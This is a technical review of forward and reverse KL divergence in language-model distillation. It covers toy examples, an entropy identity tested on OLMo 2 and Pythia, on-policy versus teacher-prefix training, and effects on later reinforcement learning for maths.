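With ToDi, the GPT-2 student averaged 18.66 Rouge-L over five test sets, compared with 18.12 with forward KL and 18.38 with reverse KL. TinyLLaMA averaged 24.83, compared with 24.00 and 24.09. The gain for GPT-2 is small. When Jung and colleagues made the weights 20% more or less sensitive to the ratio p/q, the average fell to 18.37 or 18.44, roughly the level of reverse KL. They also tested three newer teacher–student pairs. ToDi beat the better plain direction by 0.06 points on OLMo2, where that was forward KL, and by 0.06 on Qwen2.5 and 0.34 on Gemma3, where it was reverse KL.

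DRKL's reported gains are larger. Its average over five test sets was 20.83 for the small GPT-2, compared with 19.34 for reverse KL and 16.66 for forward KL. For a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, it was 23.11, compared with 21.07 and 20.91. Diversity, measured as the share of distinct word pairs in the responses, was 0.755 with forward KL, 0.601 with reverse KL and 0.622 with DRKL, so DRKL recovered only about a seventh of the difference between forward and reverse KL. The student's average confidence in its predictions was 0.75 with forward KL and 0.91 with reverse KL, the latter higher than the teacher's. These results are stronger evidence that reverse KL produces a narrower student than GPT-4's ratings are that it doesn't, although varied nonsense can also score well on the word-pair measure.

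All three papers use the same sizes of GPT-2 teacher and student and test the student on Dolly, S-NI and UnNI, so one can compare their averages over those sets:

| Paper | Forward KL | Reverse KL | AKL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 19.8 | 20.0 | 21.7 | – |
| Jung and colleagues | 21.3 | 21.6 | 21.5 | 22.1 (ToDi) |
| *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* | 19.7 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 25.2 (DRKL) |

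AKL performs best in the paper that introduced it, falls between forward and reverse KL in a second, and performs worst in a third. For the same pair of models, the advantage of reverse KL over forward KL ranges from 0.2 to 3.5 points.

Differences in training probably account for some of this. Jung and colleagues gave half the weight in their loss to cross-entropy on the reference answers, which is a form of forward KL and so makes all their students more alike. The DRKL experiments left out this term and did not start from a fine-tuned student. Starting further from the teacher should widen the gap between the directions, and the gap was wide for GPT-2. But the OPT student was trained the same way, and its two averages differed by only 0.16 points.

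## When the student cannot match the teacher in every context

Forward and reverse KL are guaranteed to share a minimum only if the student's logits can be set independently for each prefix. A language model uses the same weights for every prefix, so a change that improves its predictions after one prefix can make them worse after another. If the student is too small to match the teacher everywhere, training ends in a compromise between prefixes, which can depend on the direction of KL.

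### One distribution for two contexts

The simplest case is a student that has to use the same distribution q in two contexts. Suppose one text is about a tea drinker and another is about a coffee drinker. Both reach the words "She ordered", and the student is too small to keep track of which text it is in. Training minimises the average divergence over the two contexts, which gives these best fits:

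| | a | tea | coffee | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, tea drinker | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Teacher, coffee drinker | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Best forward-KL fit | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| Best reverse-KL fit | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.68 |

The forward-KL fit is the arithmetic mean of the teacher's two distributions. The reverse-KL fit is their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one. For "a" the geometric mean is √(0.50 × 0.50) = 0.50, and for each of the other words it is √(0.49 × 0.01) = 0.07. Dividing by their sum, 0.64, gives 0.78 for "a" and 0.11 for each of the other two words. If one context is more common, it gets a larger weight in both means.

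Statisticians use the same two means to combine forecasts from several experts. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the arithmetic mean to a logical "OR" and the geometric mean to a logical "AND". A word keeps a substantial probability under the arithmetic mean if either distribution favours it, but a low probability in either distribution lowers its geometric mean. "Tea" and "coffee" both lose probability this way, and "a" gains what they lose.

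*Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) states the identities behind these results. Write p₁ and p₂ for the teacher's two distributions, A for their arithmetic mean, G for their rescaled geometric mean, and c for the sum before rescaling (0.64 here). Then

average of KL(pᵢ||q) = KL(A||q) + average of KL(pᵢ||A)

average of KL(q||pᵢ) = KL(q||G) − log c

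The last term in each line does not depend on q. It is the divergence that remains at the best fit, 0.30 for forward KL and 0.45 for reverse KL. The rest of each objective is an ordinary KL divergence between q and a single target, so the results for a single next-token distribution still apply, with A or G in place of the teacher. Each objective has only one minimum. Longer training brings the forward-KL student closer to A and the reverse-KL student closer to G, so it does not remove the difference between them.

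The reverse-KL student is narrower than the teacher. It concentrates on the word that is likely in both contexts and treats "tea" and "coffee" equally, so it does not favour either context. In the classical picture, by contrast, one target has two peaks and the reverse-KL fit concentrates on one of them. If the bell curves N(0, 1) and N(10, 1) are instead the targets in two different contexts, and the student has to use one distribution for both, the best reverse-KL fit is N(5, 1). About 95% of its mass lies between 3 and 7, where neither target has much. With two contexts, reverse KL can therefore put the student in the valley between the peaks, the behaviour usually attributed to forward KL.

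### Why the shared word gains probability

The reverse-KL student gives "a" a probability of 0.78, although the teacher gives it 0.50 in both contexts. The excess comes from the upward push on the target token identified in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*. This push lasts as long as the student divides the remaining probability wrongly among the other tokens.

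Here the push never fades, because the student has to split the remaining probability evenly between "tea" and "coffee", while the teacher gives 98% of it to "tea" in one context and 98% to "coffee" in the other. If "a" is the target and the student gives it a probability of 0.78, the push contributes a gradient of −0.218 at its logit. The part of reverse KL that compares the two models' probabilities for "a" contributes +0.218, so the two cancel and training stops there. The paper's modified loss, DRKL, removes the upward push. With "a" as the target in both contexts, its best fit is (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), the same as under forward KL.

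According to the paper, this overconfidence should appear whenever a student is too weak to align the other tokens. But whether the student as a whole becomes narrower depends on how much the teacher's distributions have in common. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) in one context and (0.1, 0.9) in the other. Both means are then (0.5, 0.5), so entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 with either KL direction, and reverse KL does not favor either mode.

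Forward KL averages the teacher's probabilities over the two contexts, and reverse KL averages its log-probabilities. Averaging keeps the preferences that the contexts share and cancels opposite ones. A small change in the teacher's probabilities can reverse the effect on entropy. In the first example, if the teacher gives "a" 0.40 instead of 0.50 and gives 0.59 to the word that fits the context, reverse KL raises the entropy from the teacher's 0.72 to 0.78 instead of lowering it.

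Strong contradictions between contexts also add more to the reverse-KL loss than to the forward-KL loss. For two equally common contexts, the forward KL at the best fit is at most log 2, or about 0.69, while the reverse KL at its best fit has no upper limit. If the teacher's distributions are (0.999, 0.001) in one context and (0.001, 0.999) in the other, the best-fit forward KL is 0.69 and the best-fit reverse KL is 2.76.

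### A toy model with shared weights

A real student can tell most contexts apart, but only imperfectly. Zucchet and Linderman study this intermediate case with a toy model that they hope will replace the Gaussian mixture as the standard example for distillation. Each context i has a fixed vector eᵢ, and the student computes its next-token distribution as

q(· | i) = softmax(W eᵢ)

where all contexts share the matrix W. This is the output layer of a language model, with random vectors in place of the hidden states that the earlier layers would produce. The simulations also include a bias for each token.

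By default, the vocabulary has 64 tokens, the vectors have 128 entries and unit length, and there are 2,048 contexts. The teacher's distribution for each context comes from random logits, scaled so that the distribution has a chosen perplexity (the exponential of its entropy). The perplexities range from 1 to 16, so the teacher puts nearly all its probability on one token in some contexts and spreads it over many tokens in others. Training uses all contexts at every step and runs for 40,000 steps of the Adam optimiser. The results are averages over five random seeds.

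The student cannot match every distribution because it must use one matrix for all 2,048 contexts. It has 8,256 parameters, while the teacher's distributions contain 129,024 independent probabilities. With 128 contexts or fewer, the student could match every distribution exactly, because that many random vectors are linearly independent. The softmax bottleneck does not limit the student here, since the vectors have more entries than the vocabulary has tokens.

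Zucchet and colleagues calculated how many contexts a model of this kind can store accurately. The number is proportional to the number of weights divided by the number of plausible next tokens per context, up to logarithmic factors. Each stored distribution adds some noise to the logits in the other contexts, and a distribution with more plausible tokens adds noise to more logits. The student's task therefore gets harder when there are more contexts or when the teacher is more diffuse.

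Zucchet and Linderman varied the number of contexts from 192 to 67,584 and the teacher's perplexity from 1 to 32. With few contexts, the student's entropy at the end of training was almost the same as the teacher's under both forward and reverse KL. As the task got harder, forward KL always raised the student's average entropy above the teacher's. Reverse KL at first lowered it below the teacher's, but raised it above once there were too many contexts or the teacher was too diffuse.

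### Why forward KL raises average entropy

The result for forward KL is a theorem, and it holds for any softmax model that can rescale its output weights. Multiplying those weights by a factor s multiplies every logit z(j) in every context by s. This makes the distributions sharper if s is greater than one and flatter if it is less. In a given context, the derivative of forward KL with respect to s, at s = 1, is

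Σ q(j) z(j) − Σ p(j) z(j)

At a stationary point, no small change to the weights, including this rescaling, alters the loss to first order. The derivative therefore averages to zero over contexts, so the student's logits have the same average under q as under p. This is the same moment matching as in the Gaussian example, with the logits as the matched feature.

The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a number that is the same for all tokens in that context. The two averages therefore stay equal if one replaces z(j) with log q(j). With the signs reversed, the average under q is the student's entropy and the average under p is the cross-entropy. The cross-entropy is the teacher's entropy plus forward KL, so, averaged over contexts,

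H(q) = H(p) + KL(p||q)

In the tea and coffee example, this is 1.040 = 0.742 + 0.298. When a student does not match its teacher, its average entropy exceeds the teacher's by exactly the remaining divergence.

The identity holds on average over contexts and need not hold in each one. Suppose the student must use the same distribution in two contexts, where the teacher has (0.5, 0.5) in the first and (0.9, 0.1) in the second. The best forward-KL fit is (0.7, 0.3), with an entropy of 0.61. This equals the teacher's average entropy of 0.51 plus the remaining divergence of 0.10. But in the first context the teacher's entropy is 0.69, so the student is more confident than the teacher there. Zucchet and Linderman show that the identity would hold in every context if the student could also rescale its logits in each context without affecting the others. That requires one extra number per context,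 far less than the student would need to match the whole distribution. They expect the identity to hold approximately in every context for networks whose earlier layers are flexible enough.

The identity holds on average over the prefixes used in training, whether the student or the teacher wrote them, as long as training treats them as fixed.

### Why reverse KL gives no such guarantee

The same rescaling argument works for reverse KL, but it gives a bound on variance. At a stationary point, averaged over contexts, the variance of log q over the student's own samples is no larger than the variance of log p over those samples. This does not determine the student's entropy, because the variance of log q is zero both when q is uniform and when q puts all its probability on one token.

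Zucchet and Linderman explain the change from lower to higher entropy by splitting reverse KL into two terms, the cross-entropy −Σ q(j) log p(j) and an entropy term that favors spreading probability across tokens. As the teacher becomes more diffuse, log p(j) varies less from token to token, so the entropy term dominates.

When the teacher's distributions are all nearly uniform, forward and reverse KL both reduce to the same least-squares fit of the teacher's logits. If n contexts are represented by random vectors of h entries, with n larger than h, the student can reproduce only a fraction h/n of the logits' squared size. Its logits are therefore smaller than the teacher's, and its distributions are flatter. Its average entropy lies a fraction 1 − h/n of the way from the teacher's average entropy to the maximum. With 128 entries and 2,048 contexts, that fraction is 15/16. If the teacher's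 average entropy were 4.00 and the maximum were log 64 = 4.16, the student's average entropy would be about 4.15.

This calculation shows that reverse KL must eventually raise entropy, but not where the change occurs. The effect of many contexts is easier to see with a student that uses the same distribution in all of them. If the teacher gives high probability to unrelated tokens in different contexts, its log-probability averaged over contexts is nearly the same for every token, so the best reverse-KL fit is nearly uniform.

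Such hard tasks may be rare in practice. Zucchet and Linderman note that distillation is unlikely to help much when the student is this far from its teacher. In their experiments with language models, reverse KL never raised average entropy, though they expect it to raise entropy in some individual contexts.

### Between forward and reverse KL

Many distillation methods use a divergence between the two directions. The usual choice is the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both models with a mixture of the two, m = λp + (1 − λ)q:

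JS(λ) = λ KL(p||m) + (1 − λ) KL(q||m)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and λ = 0.5 gives the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence. As λ approaches 0, the mixture approaches the student's distribution, and JS(λ)/λ approaches forward KL. As λ approaches 1, the mixture approaches the teacher's distribution, and JS(λ)/(1 − λ) approaches reverse KL. Without the division, JS(λ) shrinks to zero at both ends, so implementations switch to the plain KL formulas at λ = 0 and λ = 1.

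In the tea and coffee example, the entropy of the best fit falls steadily as λ rises:

| λ | Probability of "a" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (forward KL) | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 1 (reverse KL) | 0.78 | 0.68 |

In the toy model, Zucchet and Linderman found the same gradual decline in entropy early in training, but at the end of training entropy dropped abruptly at some value of λ. This is possibly because the loss can have several minima in the weights when λ is above zero, so a small change in λ can move training from one to another. The tea and coffee student has only one minimum for each λ, and it moves continuously as λ changes.

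With a larger λ, the task has to be harder before the student's entropy starts to rise above the teacher's. How a change in λ affects diversity therefore depends on the task and on how long training lasts. A value that works well in a short run may leave the student with a very different entropy in a long one.

### Keeping only the top-k tokens

Computing the divergence over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens takes a lot of compute, so many implementations compare only the k most likely tokens at each position, as ranked by either the teacher or the student. Renormalisation ignores the remaining probability, called the tail, and rescales the k probabilities to sum to one in each model. A tail bucket instead treats all the other tokens as one extra outcome.

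Suppose the teacher assigns three tokens probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the student assigns them (0.05, 0.04, 0.91), and k is 2. If the teacher selects the tokens, renormalisation turns both distributions into (0.56, 0.44). The loss is then zero, although the student puts 91% of its probability on the third token, to which the teacher gives only 10%. A tail bucket would reveal the error, because it would compare 0.1 with 0.91. Letting the student select the tokens would also reveal it, because the student's top two include the third token.

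A tail bucket still does not constrain how the student divides probability among the tokens in the tail. With k = 1, renormalisation provides no training signal, because both models then give the one remaining token a probability of one.

Zucchet and Linderman tested these choices in the toy model with 512 contexts and k from 1 to 64, where 64 is the full vocabulary. When the student selected the tokens, renormalisation left entropy roughly the same for all k, at least early in training, while a tail bucket raised entropy more at smaller k. When the teacher selected them, the early pattern was reversed. The results were mostly similar for other values of λ. Two runs labelled "forward KL" can therefore produce students with different entropies because they shorten the sum differently.

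### Testing the identity on trained language models

In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the teacher is only implicit, so we cannot compute its entropy. But the right-hand side of the identity is the training loss, so the identity predicts that a trained model's average next-token entropy equals its loss on its training data. We can compute both quantities from the model and the text alone.

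Zucchet and Linderman checked this on OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters and on eight Pythia models. Both families have public training data. For each checkpoint in their pretraining comparison, they averaged over about two million tokens. The Pythia tokens came from the beginning, middle and end of the exact text stream the models had trained on.

Entropy and loss matched closely for all of these models. They also matched for OLMo 2 at the end of the first of its two pretraining stages, measured on first-stage data. This is a little surprising because developers usually stop pretraining before the loss converges. But the proof only requires the loss to be flat with respect to the overall scale of the logits, which can settle long before the rest of the weights do.

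Larger models had a lower loss and so a lower entropy. The entropy of the data is the same for every model on the same text, so a smaller model's extra loss is extra forward KL. The smaller model's entropy is higher by the same amount, as the theorem predicts for a student with less capacity.

Before supervised fine-tuning, the OLMo 2 models satisfied the identity on both the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data, although the theorem guarantees this only for the data they were trained on. After fine-tuning, they satisfied it only on the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning also lowered entropy on both kinds of data, even though it uses forward KL. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares the student with its current teacher. Fine-tuning data is much less varied than web text, so the new teacher has lower entropy than the old one.

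Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pretrained models tend to assign probability to tokens outside the data's support, rather than being overconfident about likely ones. The identity only partly supports this conclusion. It shows that average entropy is too high, but a student can also raise its entropy by spreading probability more evenly among plausible tokens, and it can still be overconfident in particular contexts.

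### Text that the model writes itself

The identity also does not extend to text that a pretrained model generates, because the prefixes differ from those in training. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on real text, but the exponential of its entropy per word was 61.2 on its own long generations.

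They also proved, by the same rescaling argument, a version of the identity for whole texts. One raises the model's probability for each complete text to some power, rescales the results to sum to one over all texts, and chooses the power that minimises cross-entropy. The adjusted model's entropy and cross-entropy per word are then equal. This adjustment is impractical because it requires a sum over all possible texts. Rescaling the logits one token at a time, as a language model's output weights do, does not have the same effect.

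Larger models have not solved the problem. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The entropy of the continuations was well above the models' loss on human text, and the gap grew with length. The gap was moderately smaller for larger models on programs, but hardly smaller on articles and stories. Instruction tuning lowered entropy and raised the loss on human text, and in the largest models it left entropy too low. A low loss on training prefixes is therefore weak evidence of how varied a model's own long responses will be.

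### What this changes in the argument about equivalence

When the student has enough capacity, the toy model is consistent with Wu and colleagues' conclusion that mode-seeking and mean-seeking do not appear in language-model distillation. But the conclusion does not follow for a student with limited capacity. In the tea and coffee example, the two directions have different optima even though the outcomes are discrete, the student is a softmax and training can run forever.

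Forward and reverse KL can produce different students because training was short or because the student has limited capacity. Longer training does not remove the differences caused by limited capacity. These two causes are hard to separate in real experiments. For instance, either could explain why the student in *Distillation Scaling Laws* had a higher cross-entropy with reverse KL.

However, the usual rule holds only in a weaker form. At a stationary point, a forward-KL student that falls short of its teacher always has higher entropy than the teacher on average, but not necessarily in every context. The rule for reverse KL holds only while the student can approximate the teacher reasonably well. The toy model can't be used to calculate how good that approximation must be for a particular language model, because its context vectors are random and fixed, while a real network learns which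 prefixes to treat alike.

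## From single tokens to whole responses in distillation

The proof that forward and reverse KL share a minimum applies to one next-token distribution at a time, while *MiniLLM* argues for reverse KL between distributions over whole responses. The chain rule for KL divergence connects the token and response levels, and explains why distillation methods usually combine forward KL with text from the teacher and reverse KL with text from the student.

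### The chain rule

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given its prefix. The log-ratio for a whole response is therefore a sum over positions:

log [p(response) / q(response)] = Σₜ log [p(token t | prefix t) / q(token t | prefix t)]

Sequence-level forward KL is the average of this sum over the teacher's responses. To average the term for position t, hold the prefix fixed and average over the next token first, which gives the ordinary token-level forward KL at that prefix. Then average over prefixes, which come from the teacher because the responses do. For reverse KL, the log-ratio is inverted and the student writes the responses. The results are

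sequence-level KL(p||q) = average over teacher responses of Σₜ KL(p||q) at prefix t

sequence-level KL(q||p) = average over student responses of Σₜ KL(q||p) at prefix t

Both formulas also hold for responses of different lengths, as long as the end-of-text marker counts as a token.

Suppose a maths problem has an algebraic and a geometric solution, and the first token decides between them. The teacher chooses each with probability 0.5, while the student chooses algebra with probability 0.9. After "algebra", the student continues exactly as the teacher would. After "geometry", the teacher gets the next step right with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.5. Forward KL is 0.51 at the first token and 0.37 after "geometry". Reverse KL is 0.37 at the first token and 0.51 after "geometry".

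The teacher reaches "geometry" half the time, so sequence-level forward KL is 0.51 + 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.69. The student reaches it only 10% of the time, so its weakness in geometry adds little to sequence-level reverse KL, which is 0.37 + 0.1 × 0.51 = 0.42.

A student that dropped geometry altogether would have a sequence-level reverse KL of log 2, or about 0.69, however long the solutions were, because the whole penalty comes from the first token, where the two approaches separate. In a response of 1,000 tokens, an average divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 10, so a missing approach can be a small part of the total.

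### Four objectives

Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, point out that nothing at the token level forces these pairings. The direction of KL determines how to compare two next-token distributions, and the source of the prefixes determines where to compare them. Any combination gives a usable objective:

| Prefixes from | Token-level KL | Value in the example | Closest existing method |
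|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Forward | 0.69 | Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text |
| Student | Forward | 0.55 | DAgger |
| Teacher | Reverse | 0.62 | Offline reinforcement learning |
| Student | Reverse | 0.42 | On-policy distillation |

DAgger is an imitation-learning algorithm in which the learner acts and an expert shows what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. Offline reinforcement learning improves a policy using a fixed record of another policy's behaviour. Only the first and last rows of the table contain KL divergences between distributions over whole responses.

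The usual argument for student prefixes is exposure bias: a student trained only on the teacher's text gets no practice at continuing after its own mistakes. But training on the student's own text takes more computation, because the student has to write it during training and the teacher then has to process it. For responses of 128 tokens, Zhao and colleagues estimate that an update on student text takes about 3.6 times as much computation as an update on stored teacher text with stored teacher probabilities.

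### What the usual on-policy update leaves out

When the student generates the prefixes, a change in its weights affects the loss by changing both the next-token distribution at each prefix and which prefixes are sampled. Most implementations treat the sampled text as fixed and compute the gradient only for the first effect. Zucchet and Linderman write out the gradient for the second effect. For each sampled token, it is the gradient of the token's log-probability multiplied by the divergence that accumulates later in the response.

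In the algebra and geometry example, the usual reverse-KL update has a gradient of −0.198 at the logit for "geometry", so it raises that token's probability. This update omits a term of +0.046, which is positive because choosing "geometry" more often leads the student to prefixes where it does badly. Including the term gives the full gradient of −0.152, which raises the probability more slowly.

The two updates can also converge to different probabilities. Suppose the student can set the first token's probabilities freely but is too small to improve at geometry, so a reverse KL of 0.51 always remains after that token. The usual update gives geometry a probability of 0.5, the same as the teacher. The full gradient gives it 0.375, because the best probability for each first token is proportional to the teacher's probability times exp(−remaining divergence). If the remaining divergence were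 3, the full gradient would give geometry about 0.05.

*MiniLLM* aimed to use reverse KL to make a small student concentrate on responses it can produce well. The full gradient of sequence-level reverse KL does this by steering the student away from approaches it cannot complete. The usual on-policy update lacks that mechanism, even though its loss has the same value as sequence-level reverse KL. If this update narrows the student's range of responses, the narrowing must come from the token-level effects of slow training and shared weights.

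Zucchet and Linderman note that estimating the missing part takes a lot of compute and gives very noisy results, which is a practical reason to omit it. They also note that without it, the updates do not generally follow the gradient of any fixed objective, because the student keeps changing the prefixes it trains on.

### MiniLLM and GKD

*MiniLLM* is one of the few methods that keep the full gradient. To stabilize training, it samples some tokens from a mixture of teacher and student, corrects for response length and uses a lower-variance form of the gradient. In a test with a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 student, the score for overlap with reference answers was 24.6 with all three measures, 20.4 without the mixed sampling and 14.7 without the length correction. Reverse KL still fell in those runs, but the student had learned to produce short, repetitive or meaningless strings to which the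 teacher assigns high probability, so high teacher probability does not guarantee a good answer.

With all three measures, the method beat ordinary distillation on five instruction-following test sets, across model families from 120 million to 13 billion parameters. The paper also reports that diversity barely fell. On one test set, the share of distinct four-token sequences was 99.0%, compared with 99.4% for ordinary distillation. This measures variety in wording, not variety among answers to a repeated question, but the paper argues that one correct answer is enough for many applications.

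Generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023, mixes student-written text with text from a fixed source and allows a choice of divergences. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* includes a rerun of GKD with forward KL, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student. Raising the share of student-written text from half to all of it raised average accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 64.5% to 67.2%. Switching from forward to reverse KL on student-written text raised it only slightly further, to 67.8%. On this test, most of the advantage of on-policy distillation came from the source of the text.

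The original comparison between *MiniLLM* and ordinary distillation could not show this, because it changed both the direction of KL and the source of the prefixes. Such comparisons can also be distorted because on-policy training gives the student new text at every step, while a fixed set of teacher responses may repeat. The sampling temperature at test time can distort them too, because a student with higher entropy makes more random errors at a high temperature.

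### Accuracy with forward and reverse KL

Comparisons on maths problems usually report two scores, both based on k solutions that the student writes for each problem. Avg@k is the average share of correct solutions, and Pass@k is the share of problems with at least one correct solution. Suppose one student always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, while another has an even chance on every problem. Both have an expected Avg@3 of 50%, but Pass@3 is 50% for the first and 87.5% for the second. A narrow student can therefore have a good Avg@k and a poor Pass@k.

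Zhao and colleagues tested all four objectives with Qwen3 teachers of 4 and 8 billion parameters and a 0.6-billion-parameter student. They trained for 1,000 steps on maths problems, with responses capped at 128 or 4,096 tokens, and computed each divergence over the full vocabulary. They evaluated the students on four sets of maths problems, with k equal to 3 or 5.

Reverse KL was ahead by 2.45 points on Avg@k on average, but the advantage did not carry over to Pass@k. Averages over their results, with the same teacher and prefix source on both sides, are:

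| Training length | Reverse minus forward, Avg@k | Reverse minus forward, Pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | +3.68 | +0.24 |
| 4,096 tokens | +1.21 | −1.42 |

Two of the test sets have only 30 and 40 problems, so one problem can change Pass@k by about three points. The larger sets, GSM8K and MATH500, are more reliable. After training on 4,096 tokens, Pass@k on these sets was slightly lower with reverse KL in all eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

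Long training with reverse KL also drove entropy close to zero and made responses much longer. When the teacher had 4 billion parameters and the prefixes came from the student, the reverse-KL student's answers on MATH500 averaged 8,189 tokens with a limit of 8,192, so it almost never stopped by itself. The corresponding forward-KL student averaged 2,031 tokens, although forward KL produced long answers in some other settings.

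Zhao and colleagues prevented this while still using reverse KL. They started with short responses and allowed longer ones only while entropy on separate test prompts stayed above a threshold. Avg@k on MATH500 rose from 47.4% to 61.4% and Pass@k from 60.0% to 73.7%, while the average answer shrank to 1,049 tokens. These gains are many times the gap between forward and reverse KL, so the low Pass@k after long training was largely a result of how they trained, not an inevitable effect of reverse KL. A mixture of forward and reverse KL weighted towards forward KL also kept entropy and length stable, with little or no loss of accuracy.

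The source of the prefixes mattered about as much as the direction of the KL divergence. Using student prefixes instead of teacher prefixes raised Avg@k by 1.80 points and Pass@k by 2.11.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* reports the opposite ranking. It distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter ones on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, after training a separate teacher for each task. Across both prefix sources and both learning rates tested, average accuracy was 71–73% with forward KL and 35–72% with reverse KL.

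The size of the updates is a likely reason for the disagreement. The two learning rates were 20 and 100 times the one Zhao and colleagues used, and reverse KL was much more sensitive to this setting. Without gradient clipping, reverse KL also got substantially worse, while forward KL did not. The gradients at the logits explain the difference. For forward KL, no token's gradient can exceed one in absolute value, but for reverse KL, the gradient can be arbitrarily large when the student gives a token high probability and the teacher gives it almost none. The tasks also differed. Teacher responses averaged only 94–135 tokens, and when the study switched to maths problems with responses of 622 tokens, reverse KL on student prefixes came out ahead at the lower learning rate, though with just one run per setting.

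The two studies agree on output variety. In an arithmetic game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, forward-KL and reverse-KL students trained on prefixes they wrote themselves had similar accuracy on a single attempt. With ten attempts, the forward-KL student solved significantly more problems.

### Which choice lowers entropy

On-policy distillation is known for producing students with low entropy. It normally combines student prefixes with reverse KL, so either could be the cause. Zucchet and Linderman trained the same 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with all four objectives and with teachers of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

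Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and both prefix sources. Measured on the student's own solutions, entropy was higher with student prefixes than with teacher prefixes, but the effect of KL direction was two to three times larger. Reverse KL therefore causes the narrowing, and on-policy sampling slightly counteracts it. Teacher size made almost no difference.

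No student trained on the same teacher response twice, because each run used 25,600 prompts, slightly fewer than the number of stored responses from each teacher. Each setting had only one run, but in every setting forward KL raised entropy and reverse KL lowered it. The same happened when entropy was measured on a fixed set of stored teacher solutions, where only the student's weights can change the measurement.

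In this experiment, at a sampling temperature of 1, which leaves the student's probabilities unchanged, forward KL made the student less accurate on MATH500 than before distillation, while reverse KL made it slightly more accurate. At 0.6, which sharpens the probabilities before sampling, all twelve students beat the original model's 42.9%, scoring between 43.0% and 46.3%. Much of the apparent damage from forward KL was therefore randomness that a lower temperature can remove. The two tests also differed in answer length and number of samples, so temperature may not explain the whole change.

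### What happens in later reinforcement learning

Many developers follow distillation with reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce solutions that the model sometimes produces. Zhao and colleagues continued training their student models using GRPO without a KL penalty. GRPO samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

In the clearest case, the student had trained on its own long responses with the 4-billion-parameter teacher. During reinforcement learning, the accuracy of the reverse-KL student on MATH500 fell from about 45% to 36%, while that of the forward-KL student rose from about 40% to 45%. The final tests, which allowed longer answers, show the same reversal but a smaller gain for forward KL. They also show that the pattern is less regular in the other settings:

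| Training length | Prefixes | Teacher | Forward KL, before → after | Reverse KL, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Student | 4B | 34.3 → 42.8 | 42.7 → 43.5 |
| 128 | Student | 8B | 34.4 → 38.7 | 43.2 → 40.6 |
| 128 | Teacher | 4B | 37.7 → 42.8 | 41.3 → 41.7 |
| 128 | Teacher | 8B | 38.2 → 42.3 | 43.0 → 40.2 |
| 4,096 | Student | 4B | 46.4 → 47.6 | 47.4 → 39.9 |
| 4,096 | Student | 8B | 45.7 → 37.3 | 46.8 → 36.3 |
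| 4,096 | Teacher | 4B | 42.1 → 40.6 | 43.5 → 35.1 |
| 4,096 | Teacher | 8B | 41.6 → 41.6 | 43.8 → 41.6 |

Before reinforcement learning, the reverse-KL student is ahead in every row. Afterwards, the forward-KL student is ahead in five rows, the reverse-KL student in two, and one is a tie. The forward-KL student also gained more, or lost less, in every row. Some of that difference is expected, because it started lower and had more room to improve. With student prefixes, long responses and the larger teacher, both students lost more than eight points.

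Zhao and colleagues attribute the losses to low entropy, which leaves less to explore. After long training, the reverse-KL students wrote almost up to the limit of 8,192 tokens, but reinforcement learning cut answers off at 4,096. Some of their decline may also come from first having to learn to end their answers sooner.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* partly supports the entropy explanation. Its reverse-KL students distilled at the lower learning rate improved quickly in later reinforcement learning and then collapsed. Students trained with forward KL on teacher prefixes improved steadily and finished among the best, despite starting near 0%. But so did students trained with reverse KL on teacher prefixes at the higher learning rate, so KL direction alone does not predict the outcome.

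### Treating uncertain positions differently

If reverse KL mainly causes harm where the teacher has several good options, one could add forward KL only there. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation* does this at positions where the teacher's entropy is above 0.8. A measurement on competition problems motivated the method. In the teacher's own solutions, 18.5% of tokens had an entropy of at least 1.0, about that of an even choice among three tokens, compared with 6.8% in the solutions of a student distilled with reverse KL.

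The added term improved Pass@8 more than Avg@8, as one would expect if it restores alternatives:

| Student | Gain in Avg@8 | Gain in Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | +1.16 | +1.37 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | +0.99 | +2.39 |
| 4 billion parameters | +1.80 | +5.05 |

A simpler remedy is to reward entropy directly. This kept the 1.7-billion-parameter student's entropy about as high as the new method did, but its scores on MATH500 were lower, with an Avg@8 of 66.9% compared with 68.7% for the new method, and a Pass@8 of 86.0% compared with 87.6%. The scores differ despite the similar entropy because the entropy bonus spreads probability without regard to the teacher's distribution, while forward KL spreads it over tokens to which the teacher gives high probability.

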